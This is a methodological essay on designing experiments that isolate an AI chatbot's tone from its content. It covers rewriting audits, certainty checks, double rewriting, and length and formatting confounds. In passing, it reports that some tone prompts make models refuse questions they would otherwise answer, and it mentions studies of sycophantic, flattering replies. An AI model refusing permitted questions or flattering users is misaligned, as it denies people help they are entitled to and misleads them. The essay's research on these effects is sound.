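Whatever the cause, separately trained models give different answers, which is a problem for anyone who needs matched versions. The answers can differ even when they are all correct. Shi and colleagues asked three versions of a DeepSeek model which charity began in London in 1961 after an article called "The Forgotten Prisoners". All three correctly named Amnesty International, so they would all get full marks on an accuracy test. But the untrained model dated the article to May 1961 and said it was about students in Portugal, while a trained version dated it to November 1960 and said it was about prisoners in Northern Ireland. The warm-trained version gave neither a date nor a subject for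 the article.

Researchers can also make a model warmer without retraining it, by adjusting its internal activity as it runs. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used this technique to produce models at several levels of friendliness. In a calibration study, 297 people rated the models' output for warmth and coherence. These ratings can show that the text still makes sense, but not that the facts stayed the same.

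### Asking for a persona

A persona prompt is the easiest way to get a range of tones, such as the minimal, medium and maximal warmth in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), because it needs no training. But like training, it can lower accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warm instructions into the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the question), accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after training, but one model's accuracy still fell by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

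Shi and colleagues gave two untrained models either a plain prompt or the warm prompt from that study, in which the assistant speaks as the user's closest friend. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini, plain | GPT-4o-mini, warm | Llama-8B, plain | Llama-8B, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 91.5 | 84.6 | 39.0 | 64.6 |
| Trivia | 73.2 | 62.0 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
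| Medical exam questions | 75.6 | 73.2 | 55.0 | 42.6 |
| Medical reasoning | 60.9 | 63.3 | 43.4 | 21.7 |

The warm prompt made one model worse at mathematics but made Llama much better, perhaps because the prompt's detailed instructions happened to help Llama organize its reasoning. Trivia scores may have fallen partly because the scoring required exact wording. Even so, the changes are too large and irregular for a researcher to correct afterwards. Some tone prompts also make models refuse questions they would otherwise answer.

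Asking a model for both tones at once, with the same practical content, isn't reliable either. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write an empathetic and an unempathetic reply to someone who had packed all their cutlery and had no fork for a takeaway meal. Both replies suggested chopsticks, a neighbour and disposable cutlery, but only the unempathetic one suggested using a clean pencil as a skewer.

Some notation shows what a comparison of personas measures. Let $Y(t,c)$ be the rating of an answer with tone $t$ and content $c$, and let $c_w$ and $c_n$ be the content that the warm and neutral personas produce. Then

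$$E[Y(\text{warm}, c_w) - Y(\text{neutral}, c_n)] = E[Y(\text{warm}, c_n) - Y(\text{neutral}, c_n)] + E[Y(\text{warm}, c_w) - Y(\text{warm}, c_n)].$$

The first term on the right is the tone effect, and the second is the effect of the changed content. Errors alone might not make the second term large. If raters caught every error and took off a hypothetical one point for each, a rise of 7.4 percentage points in the error rate would lower the average rating by only 0.07. Differences in advice, detail and length could easily have a larger effect, and could raise or lower the rating. A company that wants to know how customers would react to its warm chatbot, errors included, needs the whole sum, which it can measure by testing the chatbot itself. Measuring the tone effect alone requires keeping $c$ fixed.

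### Rewriting one answer step by step

For most studies, rewriting is the best compromise. It is cheap and sounds natural, and a checklist can catch most of its failures. Suppose a user writes that they have had a cold for six days, are sleeping badly and have noticed green mucus, and asks whether they need antibiotics. (All the texts that follow are invented.)

Begin by writing a neutral source answer:

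> You probably do not need antibiotics. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. Green mucus alone does not mean that you have a bacterial infection. Most colds clear up within 10 days. See a doctor if yours lasts longer than 10 days or if you have trouble breathing.

Writing the neutral version by hand is better than using a chatbot's default answer, which may already be warm. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated even the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

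Next, list the claims in the source, and freeze the numbers, names and hedges, along with any other words that set the strength of a claim. Every version has to contain the frozen words:

| Claim | Frozen words |
|---|---|
| The user probably does not need antibiotics | "probably" |
| Viruses cause colds | None |
| Antibiotics do not work against viruses | None |
| Green mucus alone does not mean a bacterial infection | "alone" |
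| Most colds clear up within 10 days | "most", "within 10 days" |
| See a doctor if the cold lasts longer than 10 days | "see a doctor", "longer than 10 days" |
| See a doctor about trouble breathing | "trouble breathing" |

Then give a language model the user's question, the source, the list and a prompt that is identical for every version except for its last line:

> Rewrite this answer in the tone described below. Include every claim on the list and no others. Copy the frozen words exactly. Do not add praise, reassurance, criticism or advice. Tone: kind and friendly. You may mention a difficulty that the user has described.

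The last line becomes "Tone: plain and matter-of-fact" for the neutral version and "Tone: curt and impersonal" for the cold version. The model rewrites the neutral source too, because rewriting also changes things like typos and formatting, whatever the intended tone, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) explain in *RATE*. The permission to mention a difficulty makes the warm reply more personal as well as kinder, and *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied those two things separately. A strict study would leave the permission out or let every version mention the same difficulty.

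A first warm draft might look like this:

> Oh no, six days is rough! The good news is that you don't need antibiotics, because colds come from viruses. Green mucus is totally normal, and you'll feel better within 10 days. If it drags on, you might want to check in with a doctor.

The draft reads well but fails on almost every line of the list. It drops "probably" and turns a statement about "most colds" into a promise about this one. It omits the warning about trouble breathing and the fact that antibiotics don't work against viruses. It also calls green mucus normal, which the source does not, and "You might want to" makes the advice sound optional. A search for the frozen words would flag this draft immediately, but only a person would notice the new claim about mucus.

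After another attempt or some editing by hand, the three versions might be:

- Warm: "I'm sorry you're sleeping badly! You probably don't need antibiotics. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Green mucus alone doesn't mean that you have a bacterial infection. Most colds clear up within 10 days. Please see a doctor if yours lasts longer than 10 days or if you have trouble breathing. I hope you get some rest tonight."
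- Neutral: "You probably do not need antibiotics. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics do not work against them. Green mucus alone does not mean that the infection is bacterial. Most colds clear up within 10 days. If yours lasts longer than 10 days or you have trouble breathing, see a doctor."
- Cold: "Right. Antibiotics. You probably do not need them. Viruses cause colds. Antibiotics do not work against viruses. Green mucus alone does not mean a bacterial infection. Most colds clear up within 10 days. Longer than 10 days, or trouble breathing: see a doctor."

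The warm reply expresses sympathy only for something the user mentioned, and "I hope you get some rest" is a wish, which can't be false. The cold reply is curt without criticizing anyone. The replies still differ in length, at 61, 49 and 43 words.

Finally, researchers should log the full prompts, the settings, the date, every manual edit and the exact version of the model, since companies often update a model without changing its name. The log should include rejected drafts, because a researcher who picks the best of ten warm drafts but accepts the first cold one has given the warm version an advantage unrelated to tone. Good records also let other people test the conclusions. Ibrahim and colleagues published their prompts and named the dated version of GPT-4o they used for the rewriting, and Shi and colleagues reused the warm prompt to test the rival explanation.

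## Checking that a rewrite changed only the tone

A rewrite can read well without matching its source, as the first warm draft about the cold showed. The best order for an audit is to compare the claims, then ask readers whether the advice is the same, and then measure how warm each version seems. Readers' impressions are of little use while the content is still wrong, and fixing the content can change the tone.

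### Comparing the claims

The claim check has to run in both directions. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, turned it into two scores when they had language models edit 163 physicians' replies to prostate cancer patients to make them more empathetic:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{facts in the original that the edit supports}}{\text{facts in the original}}$$

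$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{facts in the edit that the original supports}}{\text{facts in the edit}}$$

Low recall means the edit lost something, and low precision means it added something. Either score alone can miss a change in the strength of a claim. The failed draft turned "You probably do not need antibiotics" into "you don't need antibiotics". The stronger statement implies the weaker one, so only precision falls. When advice is weakened to "you might want to check in with a doctor", the original still supports it, so only recall falls.

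Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the four models, kept 92% of the original facts, and the originals supported 91% of the facts in its edits. Three smaller open models kept about 79%, and 21% to 25% of the facts in their edits were new. When Luo and colleagues asked Gemini for "extreme" empathy, it kept about the same share of the original facts, but the originals supported only 78% of the facts in its edits. The stronger request for warmth mostly added claims. The smaller models did worst on short replies, perhaps because a model treats a brief answer as incomplete.

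Two urologists also read one model's edits, without seeing the scores, and flagged 32 of the 163. Thirteen of these recommended follow-up care that the physician had not mentioned, 11 contained assumptions or errors, four gave false reassurance or caused needless fear, and four added unrequested advice, such as a tip about a seat with more cushioning.

Researchers can have a language model list and compare the facts, but a person should review whatever it flags. Human checkers confirmed 139 of the 191 facts that the automatic check marked as lost. The model also had instructions to skip empathetic expressions, and it caught only half of the false reassurance that the urologists had found, compared with 91% of their flagged errors overall. There were only a few cases of false reassurance, however. Reassurance is one of the most likely additions in a tone experiment, so the list of claims should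 include phrases like "you'll be fine".

Certainty needs its own check because a rewrite can drop a hedge and still keep every frozen word. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One report listed a lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase named it as the cause. Across the models, paraphrasing changed the stated certainty of 38% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it.

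For the scientific sentences, instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the certainty unchanged reduced the average rate from 51% to 40% and made increases about as common as decreases. Balanced errors partly cancel when averaged over many items, but only if the balance is the same in the warm and neutral versions. Serious changes are probably much rarer than these percentages, which include slight shifts, and human judges agreed only weakly about which text sounded more certain.

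Belem and colleagues' method for detecting these shifts suits an audit well. They gave a language model both texts without saying which was the original, asked which one expressed the main finding with more certainty, and asked again with the order reversed. If the model chose a different text the second time, they counted the pair as a tie. The model's judgments matched the average human judgment better than a typical individual's did.

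### Asking readers about the advice

Readers may take different advice from the two versions even if every claim matches. For example, the warm version may surround "see a doctor" with so many good wishes that it no longer sounds important. Researchers can check for this by showing both versions in random order to people who don't know the study's purpose or which version is the original, and asking whether someone who followed one version would act differently from someone who followed the other.

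These readers will still notice that one version is kinder. In a stricter test, each person reads only one version and then says what they would do and when they would seek help. In the example about the cold, people should mention the 10-day limit and trouble breathing equally often after each version.

One reader is not enough. When four researchers judged the rewritten scientific claims for Wu and colleagues, the share they found consistent ranged from 74.5% for rewrites meant to impress reviewers to 90% for claims with one decorative word added. But their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.25. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

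$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose two readers judge 100 pairs and each flags 10, but they flag only three of the same pairs. They agree on 86 pairs, but chance alone would give 82, so kappa is 0.04/0.18, or 0.22. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to one answer being much more common, is 0.83. Together, the two numbers show that the readers agree changes are rare but disagree about which pairs contain them. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern, with an AC1 of 0.71. A majority vote would therefore discard useful warnings, so it is safer to inspect every pair that at least one reader flags.

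### Measuring what readers perceive

A rewrite can keep the content but fail to change the tone. When *PersonaFactory* (2026) rewrote users' prompts in the styles of many invented people, the rewrites kept the intent in 96.6% of cases but took on the intended style in only 67.1%. Strict instructions can make this failure worse. On a small set of general medical questions, a stricter prompt from Luo and colleagues raised precision from 0.89 to 0.93, but AI judges usually found its replies less empathetic.

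A manipulation check should therefore measure warmth along with qualities that ought to stay the same, such as confidence, competence, clarity and naturalness. Here are invented results on seven-point scales:

| Quality | Warm | Neutral | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 5.3 | 3.8 | +1.5 (1.3 to 1.7) |
| Confidence | 5.0 | 5.1 | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.1) |
| Competence | 5.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 (−0.2 to 0.2) |
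| Clarity | 5.6 | 5.5 | +0.1 (−0.1 to 0.3) |
| Naturalness | 4.7 | 5.3 | −0.6 (−0.8 to −0.4) |

The researcher should decide beforehand how large a difference to accept, because a small study can easily find "no significant difference" even when a real one exists. If the limit is 0.4, confidence, competence and clarity pass because their whole intervals lie within it. Naturalness fails, so the warm texts need revising.

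A shift in perceived competence could come from a fault in the text or from what readers infer from its tone, so the researcher should rule out a fault first.

A separate group should do these ratings. If participants in the main experiment did them first, the questions about warmth would draw their attention to it. If they did them afterwards, their opinion of the answer might influence their ratings.

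Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, show what can happen without such a check. They gave 115 people 15 pieces of medical advice, which an AI tool had written in either confident or tentative wording. (Stated certainty is content rather than tone, but the same problem arises with warmth.) Participants rated how confident the chatbot sounded on a seven-point scale. Averaging the published scores for each scenario gives:

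| | Confident wording | Tentative wording |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| Inaccurate advice | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Participants rated both wordings as almost equally confident, while accurate advice scored about 1.3 points higher than inaccurate advice. Denecke and Gabarron suggest that phrasing alone may not convey uncertainty, but the two wordings may also have been too similar. One "tentative" reply described a headache with disturbed vision as "probably just eye strain", which is quite reassuring. One "confident" reply included the claim that heartburn is never dangerous, followed by a disclaimer. Participants also judged accuracy and confidence together, so those who thought the advice was wrong may have rated it lower on both.

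Denecke and Gabarron acknowledge that they never checked whether the tones differed, that they did not vary wording and accuracy independently, and that everyone saw the scenarios in the same order. Their statistical tests compared how confident each reply sounded with people's willingness to follow it, and none compared confident with tentative wording. The study is therefore weak evidence for its conclusion that a chatbot's tone has little influence on users.

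### When the neutral version is already warm

A check can also pass statistically and still reveal a problem. In *Personalized to Persuade*, participants noticed the difference in warmth (t = 7.70), but they rated even the neutral assistant at 4.49 out of 7, above the midpoint. Such a study measures the effect of adding warmth to an assistant that people already find fairly warm. If it finds no effect, extra warmth may be useless, but removing the existing warmth could still matter.

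A small contrast also shrinks the effect. Suppose that each extra point of perceived warmth changes the rating by $\beta$, and that the versions differ by $\Delta$ points of warmth. Then

$$\tau = \beta\Delta.$$

If $\beta$ is 0.3, a contrast of 1.5 points produces a tone effect of 0.45, and a contrast of 0.5 produces 0.15. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a study would need about 80 raters per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the larger effect. With a third of the contrast, it would need nine times as many, or about 700 per version.

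Dividing the estimated effect by $\Delta$ gives an effect per point of warmth. Using this to compare studies with different contrasts assumes that every point has the same effect and that the versions influence ratings only through perceived warmth. When $\Delta$ is small, the division also magnifies errors in the estimate.

If the versions differ too little in tone, making the neutral version plainer or adding a cold one is usually safer than making the warm version warmer. The results from Luo and colleagues suggest that adding warmth will bring in new claims.

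### An audit of 50 rewrites

Suppose a researcher has warm and neutral versions of 50 answers. Before starting, the researcher adopts a rule: repair an item if a change to one sentence will fix it, and put the repaired item through the whole audit again. Discard any item that needs more than that or fails again. These are the invented results:

| Check | Items entering | Failed | Repaired | Discarded | Items left |
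|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 50 | 19 | 15 | 4 | 46 |
| Advice | 46 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 44 |
| Perception | 44 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 41 |

Of the 19 items that failed the claim check, seven had lost a caveat or hedge, five had added reassurance, four had a weaker warning and three had added other facts or advice. At the last check, three warm versions were hardly warmer than the neutral ones and two sounded unnatural. An item discarded in one tone has to be discarded in all of them, or the warm and neutral groups will answer different questions. The people who decide which items to discard should not have seen the ratings from the main experiment.

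Discarding items changes the mix of questions that the result represents. Suppose 20 of the 50 questions concerned serious symptoms, and seven of the nine discarded items came from this group because their warnings were hard to keep intact. Serious questions would then make up 32% of the remaining items instead of 40%. If warmth lowers ratings by 0.2 on serious questions and raises them by 0.4 on the rest, the discards alone raise the average effect from 0.16 to 0.21.

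Giving the remaining serious questions more weight would bring the average back to 0.16 if they resemble the ones that were lost. They may not, because their answers were easier to make warm. The researcher should report how many items of each kind failed and limit the conclusion to answers whose tone can be changed without changing their content.

With several hundred items, a team might audit only a random sample. If it checks 60 of 600 pairs and finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would mean up to 30 faulty pairs in the experiment. When a sample has no faults, the upper 95% limit on the fault rate is roughly three divided by the sample size.

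### The style of the rewriting model

Language models also add their own style when they revise text. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models revised 300 personal narratives. When the prompt simply asked for improvement, each of the 13 measures of style moved in the same direction for all three models. The vocabulary became more varied and the punctuation more elaborate, while contractions and first-person words became rarer. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked models for minimal edits to student essays, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

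A rewrite of a human answer in a "neutral" tone may be more formal than the original and so seem colder. Answers that a chatbot wrote would probably change less. The warm rewrites may also resemble one another. If 41 warm replies all begin with "I'm sorry to hear that," the study largely measures the effect of that opening. Using several models and prompts can show whether the result depends on how one model writes warm replies.

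Some answers have no natural warm or cold form. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, then change it back. The resulting question was whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". A warm rewrite of a remark about smoking referred to "enjoying" a cigarette a day. No real assistant would write like this, and raters may mark the text down for being strange. Naturalness ratings should catch such cases, and including some real chatbot replies gives raters a comparison.

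### Rewriting twice

Comparing original answers with rewrites in another tone confounds tone with anything else the rewriting changed. Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by testing whether a film review's score depends on it starting with a vowel, which should not affect quality. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, asked GPT-4o to change only how each review began, and scored the texts with a reward model. One review full of typos scored −7.6, and its rewrite, which started with a consonant, scored −5.6. GPT-4o had also corrected the typos, so comparing only these two scores would make the vowel appear to lower the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the rewrite to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6.

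Their method, called RATE, therefore compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite, so that a model has processed both texts. Let $\text{Re}(y,t)$ be a rewrite of answer $y$ in tone $t$, and let $R$ be the score. If the original is warm, the difference is

$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,\text{neutral}),\text{warm})) - R(\text{Re}(y,\text{neutral})),$$

and if the original is neutral, it is

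$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(y,\text{warm})) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,\text{warm}),\text{neutral})).$$

The average of $\delta$ over all the answers estimates the tone effect. To see why, suppose the score is the sum of a part that depends on tone and content, $f(t,c)$, and a part that depends on the marks of rewriting, $g(m)$. Then

$$E[\delta] = E[f(\text{warm},c) - f(\text{neutral},c)] + E[g(m_{\text{warm}})] - E[g(m_{\text{neutral}})].$$

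The last two terms cancel if the model leaves the same kinds of marks whichever way it changes the tone. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased if the marks don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of tone. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost them only about $60.

Double rewriting assumes that the model leaves the same marks in both directions, which is doubtful for tone. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had AI judges score the quality of rewrites from 1 to 10. Ordinary rewrites averaged 9.38 when the model was adding a feature and 7.97 when it was removing one, and a second judge found a similar gap. These scores don't measure the marks themselves, but a model that does worse in one direction probably leaves different marks in that direction. Requests for empathy also add claims, and there is no reason to expect requests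 for neutrality to add the same ones. Double rewriting cancels corrected typos but not reassurance that appears only in the warm version, so both texts still have to go through the content audit.

The rewrite in each pair has also gone through the model one more time than the original. This may matter for medical answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences that Belem and colleagues studied after one paraphrase, and of 40% after five. Starting from equal numbers of warm and neutral originals helps, because each tone then gets the extra pass in half the pairs.

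RATE was designed for reward models, and the assumption that effects add up may fail with people. A reader might ignore machine-like polish in a plain answer but find it insincere in a sympathetic one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, showed double rewrites to people and collected three judgments on each of 100 pairs for every feature. One feature was sycophancy, but the flattering versions also agreed with the user, so the comparison does not isolate tone.

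Double rewriting is most useful when a study starts from real answers in a mixture of tones. If the source is a neutral answer written by hand, a single rewrite in each tone is simpler, as in the example about the cold. Neither method works for an item whose tone depends on its content. For example, when GPT-4o was told to change only the sentiment of a sentence that called some vegetables "popular choices", it called them "unpopular choices". When it reversed the sentiment again, it called them "unique and exciting options".

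## Keeping length, formatting and readability from standing in for tone

A warm version can pass every check on its claims and still differ from the neutral one in ways that have little to do with kindness. For example, the warm reply about the cold has 61 words and the neutral one has 49, because the warm reply adds sympathy and good wishes. Raters who prefer the warm reply may like the sympathy, or they may think a longer reply took more care. The comparison by Ayers and colleagues raised the same doubt, because its chatbot replies were much longer.

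Warm text also tends to be easier to read, because friendly writers use short sentences, contractions and everyday words. The usual measure is the Flesch reading ease score, on which higher numbers mean easier text:

$$206.835 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Suppose a neutral answer has 50 words, 4 sentences and 80 syllables, which gives it a Flesch reading ease score of 59. Adding "Great question!" at the start and "Hope that helps!" at the end raises the score to 65, even though the explanation is unchanged.

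A language model asked for a warmer tone may also simplify the explanation. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the assistant followed a template of one direct answer, three bullet points and a closing sentence, which kept length nearly constant. Answers that didn't mention the participant's background averaged 97.5 words in the neutral tone and 97.6 in the warm one. But their reading-ease score was higher in the warm tone, at 33.9 compared with 26.4. The greetings explain only part of this difference, because the score for the bullet points alone rose from 17.6 to 21.2.

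Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) point out in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that ease of reading can improve people's impression of a text, whatever its substance. It could also worsen that impression, since jargon makes some explanations sound more expert. A researcher therefore can't assume whether the more readable answer will be rated higher or lower.

Layout also often changes with tone. LMArena published a sample "very positive" answer to a trivia question about which actor owned a Doberman called Kirk. The answer is full of emoji, runs to more than 200 words, and ends with a list of "tidbits" and a list of sources. A user who voted for it might have liked any of these features.

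### What longer explanations do to confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in January 2025. They showed 179 people answers from one of three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Each person judged answers to 40 questions and saw each question once. The explanations came in three lengths, crossed with three levels of stated certainty. The briefest gave only the answer and the certainty ("I am not sure that the answer is [A]"), typically in 9 words. Short explanations added a reason and had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, while long ones had a median of 64 to 115.

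People were more confident in answers with longer explanations. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, which means that the data were 25 times as probable if length mattered as if it did not. For short explanations against none, it was over 100. (A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.)

The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the Bayes factor gave moderate evidence for no difference.

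This is good evidence that more explanation raises confidence, but weaker evidence about the length that warmth adds. The long explanations contained more reasons, which count as content, whereas a warm sentence like "I hope you get some rest tonight" adds length without adding reasons. The participants also mostly lacked the expertise to check the answers. They went along with the model 82% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Experts might pay less attention to length.

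*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Researchers often make cold versions by cutting words, so lower ratings for those versions may reflect their length rather than their tone.

People also differ in how much they value length. Chen and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models. Among responses to the same prompt, length and formatting predicted ratings at least as well as text measures of qualities covered in a survey, such as factuality and helpfulness. Participants who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight. But the priorities people stated in the survey did not predict this weight, so a questionnaire about general priorities would not identify the raters who reward length.

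A longer answer can also take longer to appear on the screen. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes another public leaderboard, found that users tended to prefer answers that loaded more slowly. Scale AI suspects that users take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but other differences between the models could explain the preference. A tone experiment can easily avoid this problem by showing each reply all at once.

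### How leaderboards adjust for style

Public leaderboards can't rewrite the answers that people vote on, so they adjust the votes by regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how this works on Chatbot Arena, the voting site that later became LMArena and is now called Arena. LMSYS added measures of style to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

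Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers on style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's weight in the votes. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values before standardizing it, so a gap of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The same reasoning applies to tone experiments because one sentence of sympathy changes a short reply far more than a long one.

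The features were length and three kinds of markdown, the plain-text marks that produce headings, lists and bold type. LMSYS estimated these weights:

| Feature | Adjusting for length and markdown | Adjusting for markdown only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 |

A weight of 0.249 means that an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win 56% of votes if the two were otherwise evenly matched. Lists appear more than three times as important when the regression leaves out length, because long answers tend to contain more lists. After the full adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

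The measured effects of length and formatting depend on the site and the method. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site. An answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 27% higher odds of winning when bold was the only feature in the regression. The figure fell to 19% with other formatting in the model, and to 11% with length and language as well. The figure for length was only 8%, whereas LMSYS had found that length mattered far more than bold. Zilinskas and colleagues used the raw difference between answers instead of the proportional one, which may explain part of the disagreement. A French reading ease score had no clear association with votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, its search leaderboard went back to unadjusted scores by default in August 2025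 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

The regression can show how much a ranking depends on style. In the French data, the full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. But the regression can't show why users preferred longer answers, which may have been more complete. In that case, the adjustment takes away credit the model earned. When Zilinskas and colleagues compared the adjusted ranking with outside benchmarks, they found no evidence that it measured capability better than the unadjusted one, and they recommend publishing both.

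A long answer full of facts may also win a vote despite containing errors, so in July 2026 Arena added a ranking that combines votes with a direct check of factual claims. If the concern is that style hides errors, checking for them is better than penalizing length.

None of these weights can correct a tone experiment after the fact. For example, we can't use the 0.249 from LMSYS to work out a bonus for the 12 extra words and subtract it from the effect of warmth, because that weight comes from different answers by different models, and part of it probably reflects quality. The experimenter can control the texts, so it is better to deal with length before anyone rates them.

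### Making the versions comparable

| Remedy | What the researcher does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal word budget | Sets the same length for every version | Sympathy takes words away from the explanation |
| Neutral padding | Adds filler to the neutral version | Filler dilutes the argument and may sound cold |
| Trimming | Cuts the warm version | The cuts remove warmth |
| Identical layout | Uses the same paragraphs, lists and bold type | The layout may suit one tone better |
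| Crossing length with tone | Writes a short and a long version in each tone | Twice as many texts to write and audit |

The two replies about the cold show why the first three remedies are awkward. Trimming the warm reply to 49 words would remove the sympathy and the good wishes, leaving only "please" and a few contractions to convey warmth. A manipulation check would then probably show almost no difference in tone.

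Padding the neutral reply to 61 words is just as easy. The sentence "This is a reply to your question about antibiotics for a cold" has 12 words and adds no claim. But it delays the advice and sounds like a form letter. If raters then prefer the warm reply, they may dislike the filler. Padding with real information would avoid that problem but change the content.

If each reply is limited to 55 words, the warm one has to fit all six claims into the words left after the sympathy. To meet the limit, a language model may drop a warning or compress two sentences into one. A looser rule, such as keeping lengths within 10% of each other, distorts the content less. Neither rule controls readability, since the flood-budget assistant's replies differed in readability despite having equal word counts. The surest way to control readability is to add tone blocks to an unchanged explanation.

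Giving every version of an answer the same layout is the easiest remedy and almost always worth using. It matters for reward models too, because *From Lists to Emojis* found that preference models favour lists, links, bold type and emoji, and that biasing less than 1% of the training data was enough to create a strong format bias. However, a bulleted list can make a sympathetic reply feel like a leaflet, so a result from bulleted replies may not hold for ordinary paragraphs.

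Crossing length with tone is the only one of these remedies that measures the effect of length instead of trying to remove it. The result depends on what is added to make the long versions longer. Wordier phrasing, repetition and extra reasons are different treatments, and only extra reasons resemble the long explanations that Steyvers and colleagues used. Both tones should get the same kind of extra material. To save work, a researcher can cross length with tone on a subset of items and match lengths in the rest.

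### Splitting a gap of 0.6

Suppose a crossed experiment produces these invented average ratings on a five-point scale:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Warm | 4.2 | 4.6 |

A researcher who had tested only the neutral short and warm long replies would have found a gap of 0.6 and might have credited all of it to warmth. With all four averages, the gap splits into tone and length in two ways:

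$$4.6 - 4.0 = \underbrace{(4.2 - 4.0)}_{\text{tone, short: } 0.2} + \underbrace{(4.6 - 4.2)}_{\text{length, warm: } 0.4}$$

$$4.6 - 4.0 = \underbrace{(4.3 - 4.0)}_{\text{length, neutral: } 0.3} + \underbrace{(4.6 - 4.3)}_{\text{tone, long: } 0.3}$$

Both are correct. They differ because warmth adds 0.2 to a short reply and 0.3 to a long one, an interaction of 0.1. Each comparison suits a different decision:

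| What a company wants to know | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Would warmth improve our short replies if they stayed short? | Warm short − neutral short | 0.2 |
| Would warmth improve our long replies? | Warm long − neutral long | 0.3 |
| Would our plain replies do better if they were longer? | Neutral long − neutral short | 0.3 |
| Should our warm chatbot say more? | Warm long − warm short | 0.4 |
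| Should we replace short, plain replies with long, warm ones? | Warm long − neutral short | 0.6 |

The researcher can summarize the results by averaging the tone effect over both lengths, which gives 0.25, and the length effect over both tones, which gives 0.35. These add up to 0.6, but 0.25 is the average tone effect for a company whose replies are half short and half long.

The interaction could easily be due to chance. With 200 raters per version, one rating each and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.07 for the average tone effect and 0.14 for the interaction. An experiment would need about 3,100 raters per version to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.1. With only 200, the researcher should report the average tone effect and put little weight on the difference between 0.2 and 0.3.

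### Why adding length to the regression fails

Adjusting for word count is an unreliable way to handle answers of unequal length, because tone can affect length. Adjustment works for things that tone can't affect, such as a rater's age. Arena does something similar when it adjusts for an advantage that some of its votes give to the model on the left of the screen, since an answer's style doesn't affect its position.

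When the warm instructions themselves make a reply longer, length is a mediator, a step on the path from the cause to the outcome. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which adjusts an automated chatbot evaluation for length, also calls length an undesirable mediator. Comparing only warm and neutral replies of equal length partly undoes the random assignment, because the replies that happen to match in length may answer different kinds of questions.

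Here is an invented case in which neither tone nor length has any effect, but raters give higher scores to answers to complicated questions:

| | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 40 words, rated 3.8 | 60 words, rated 3.8 |
| Complicated question | 60 words, rated 4.1 | 80 words, rated 4.1 |

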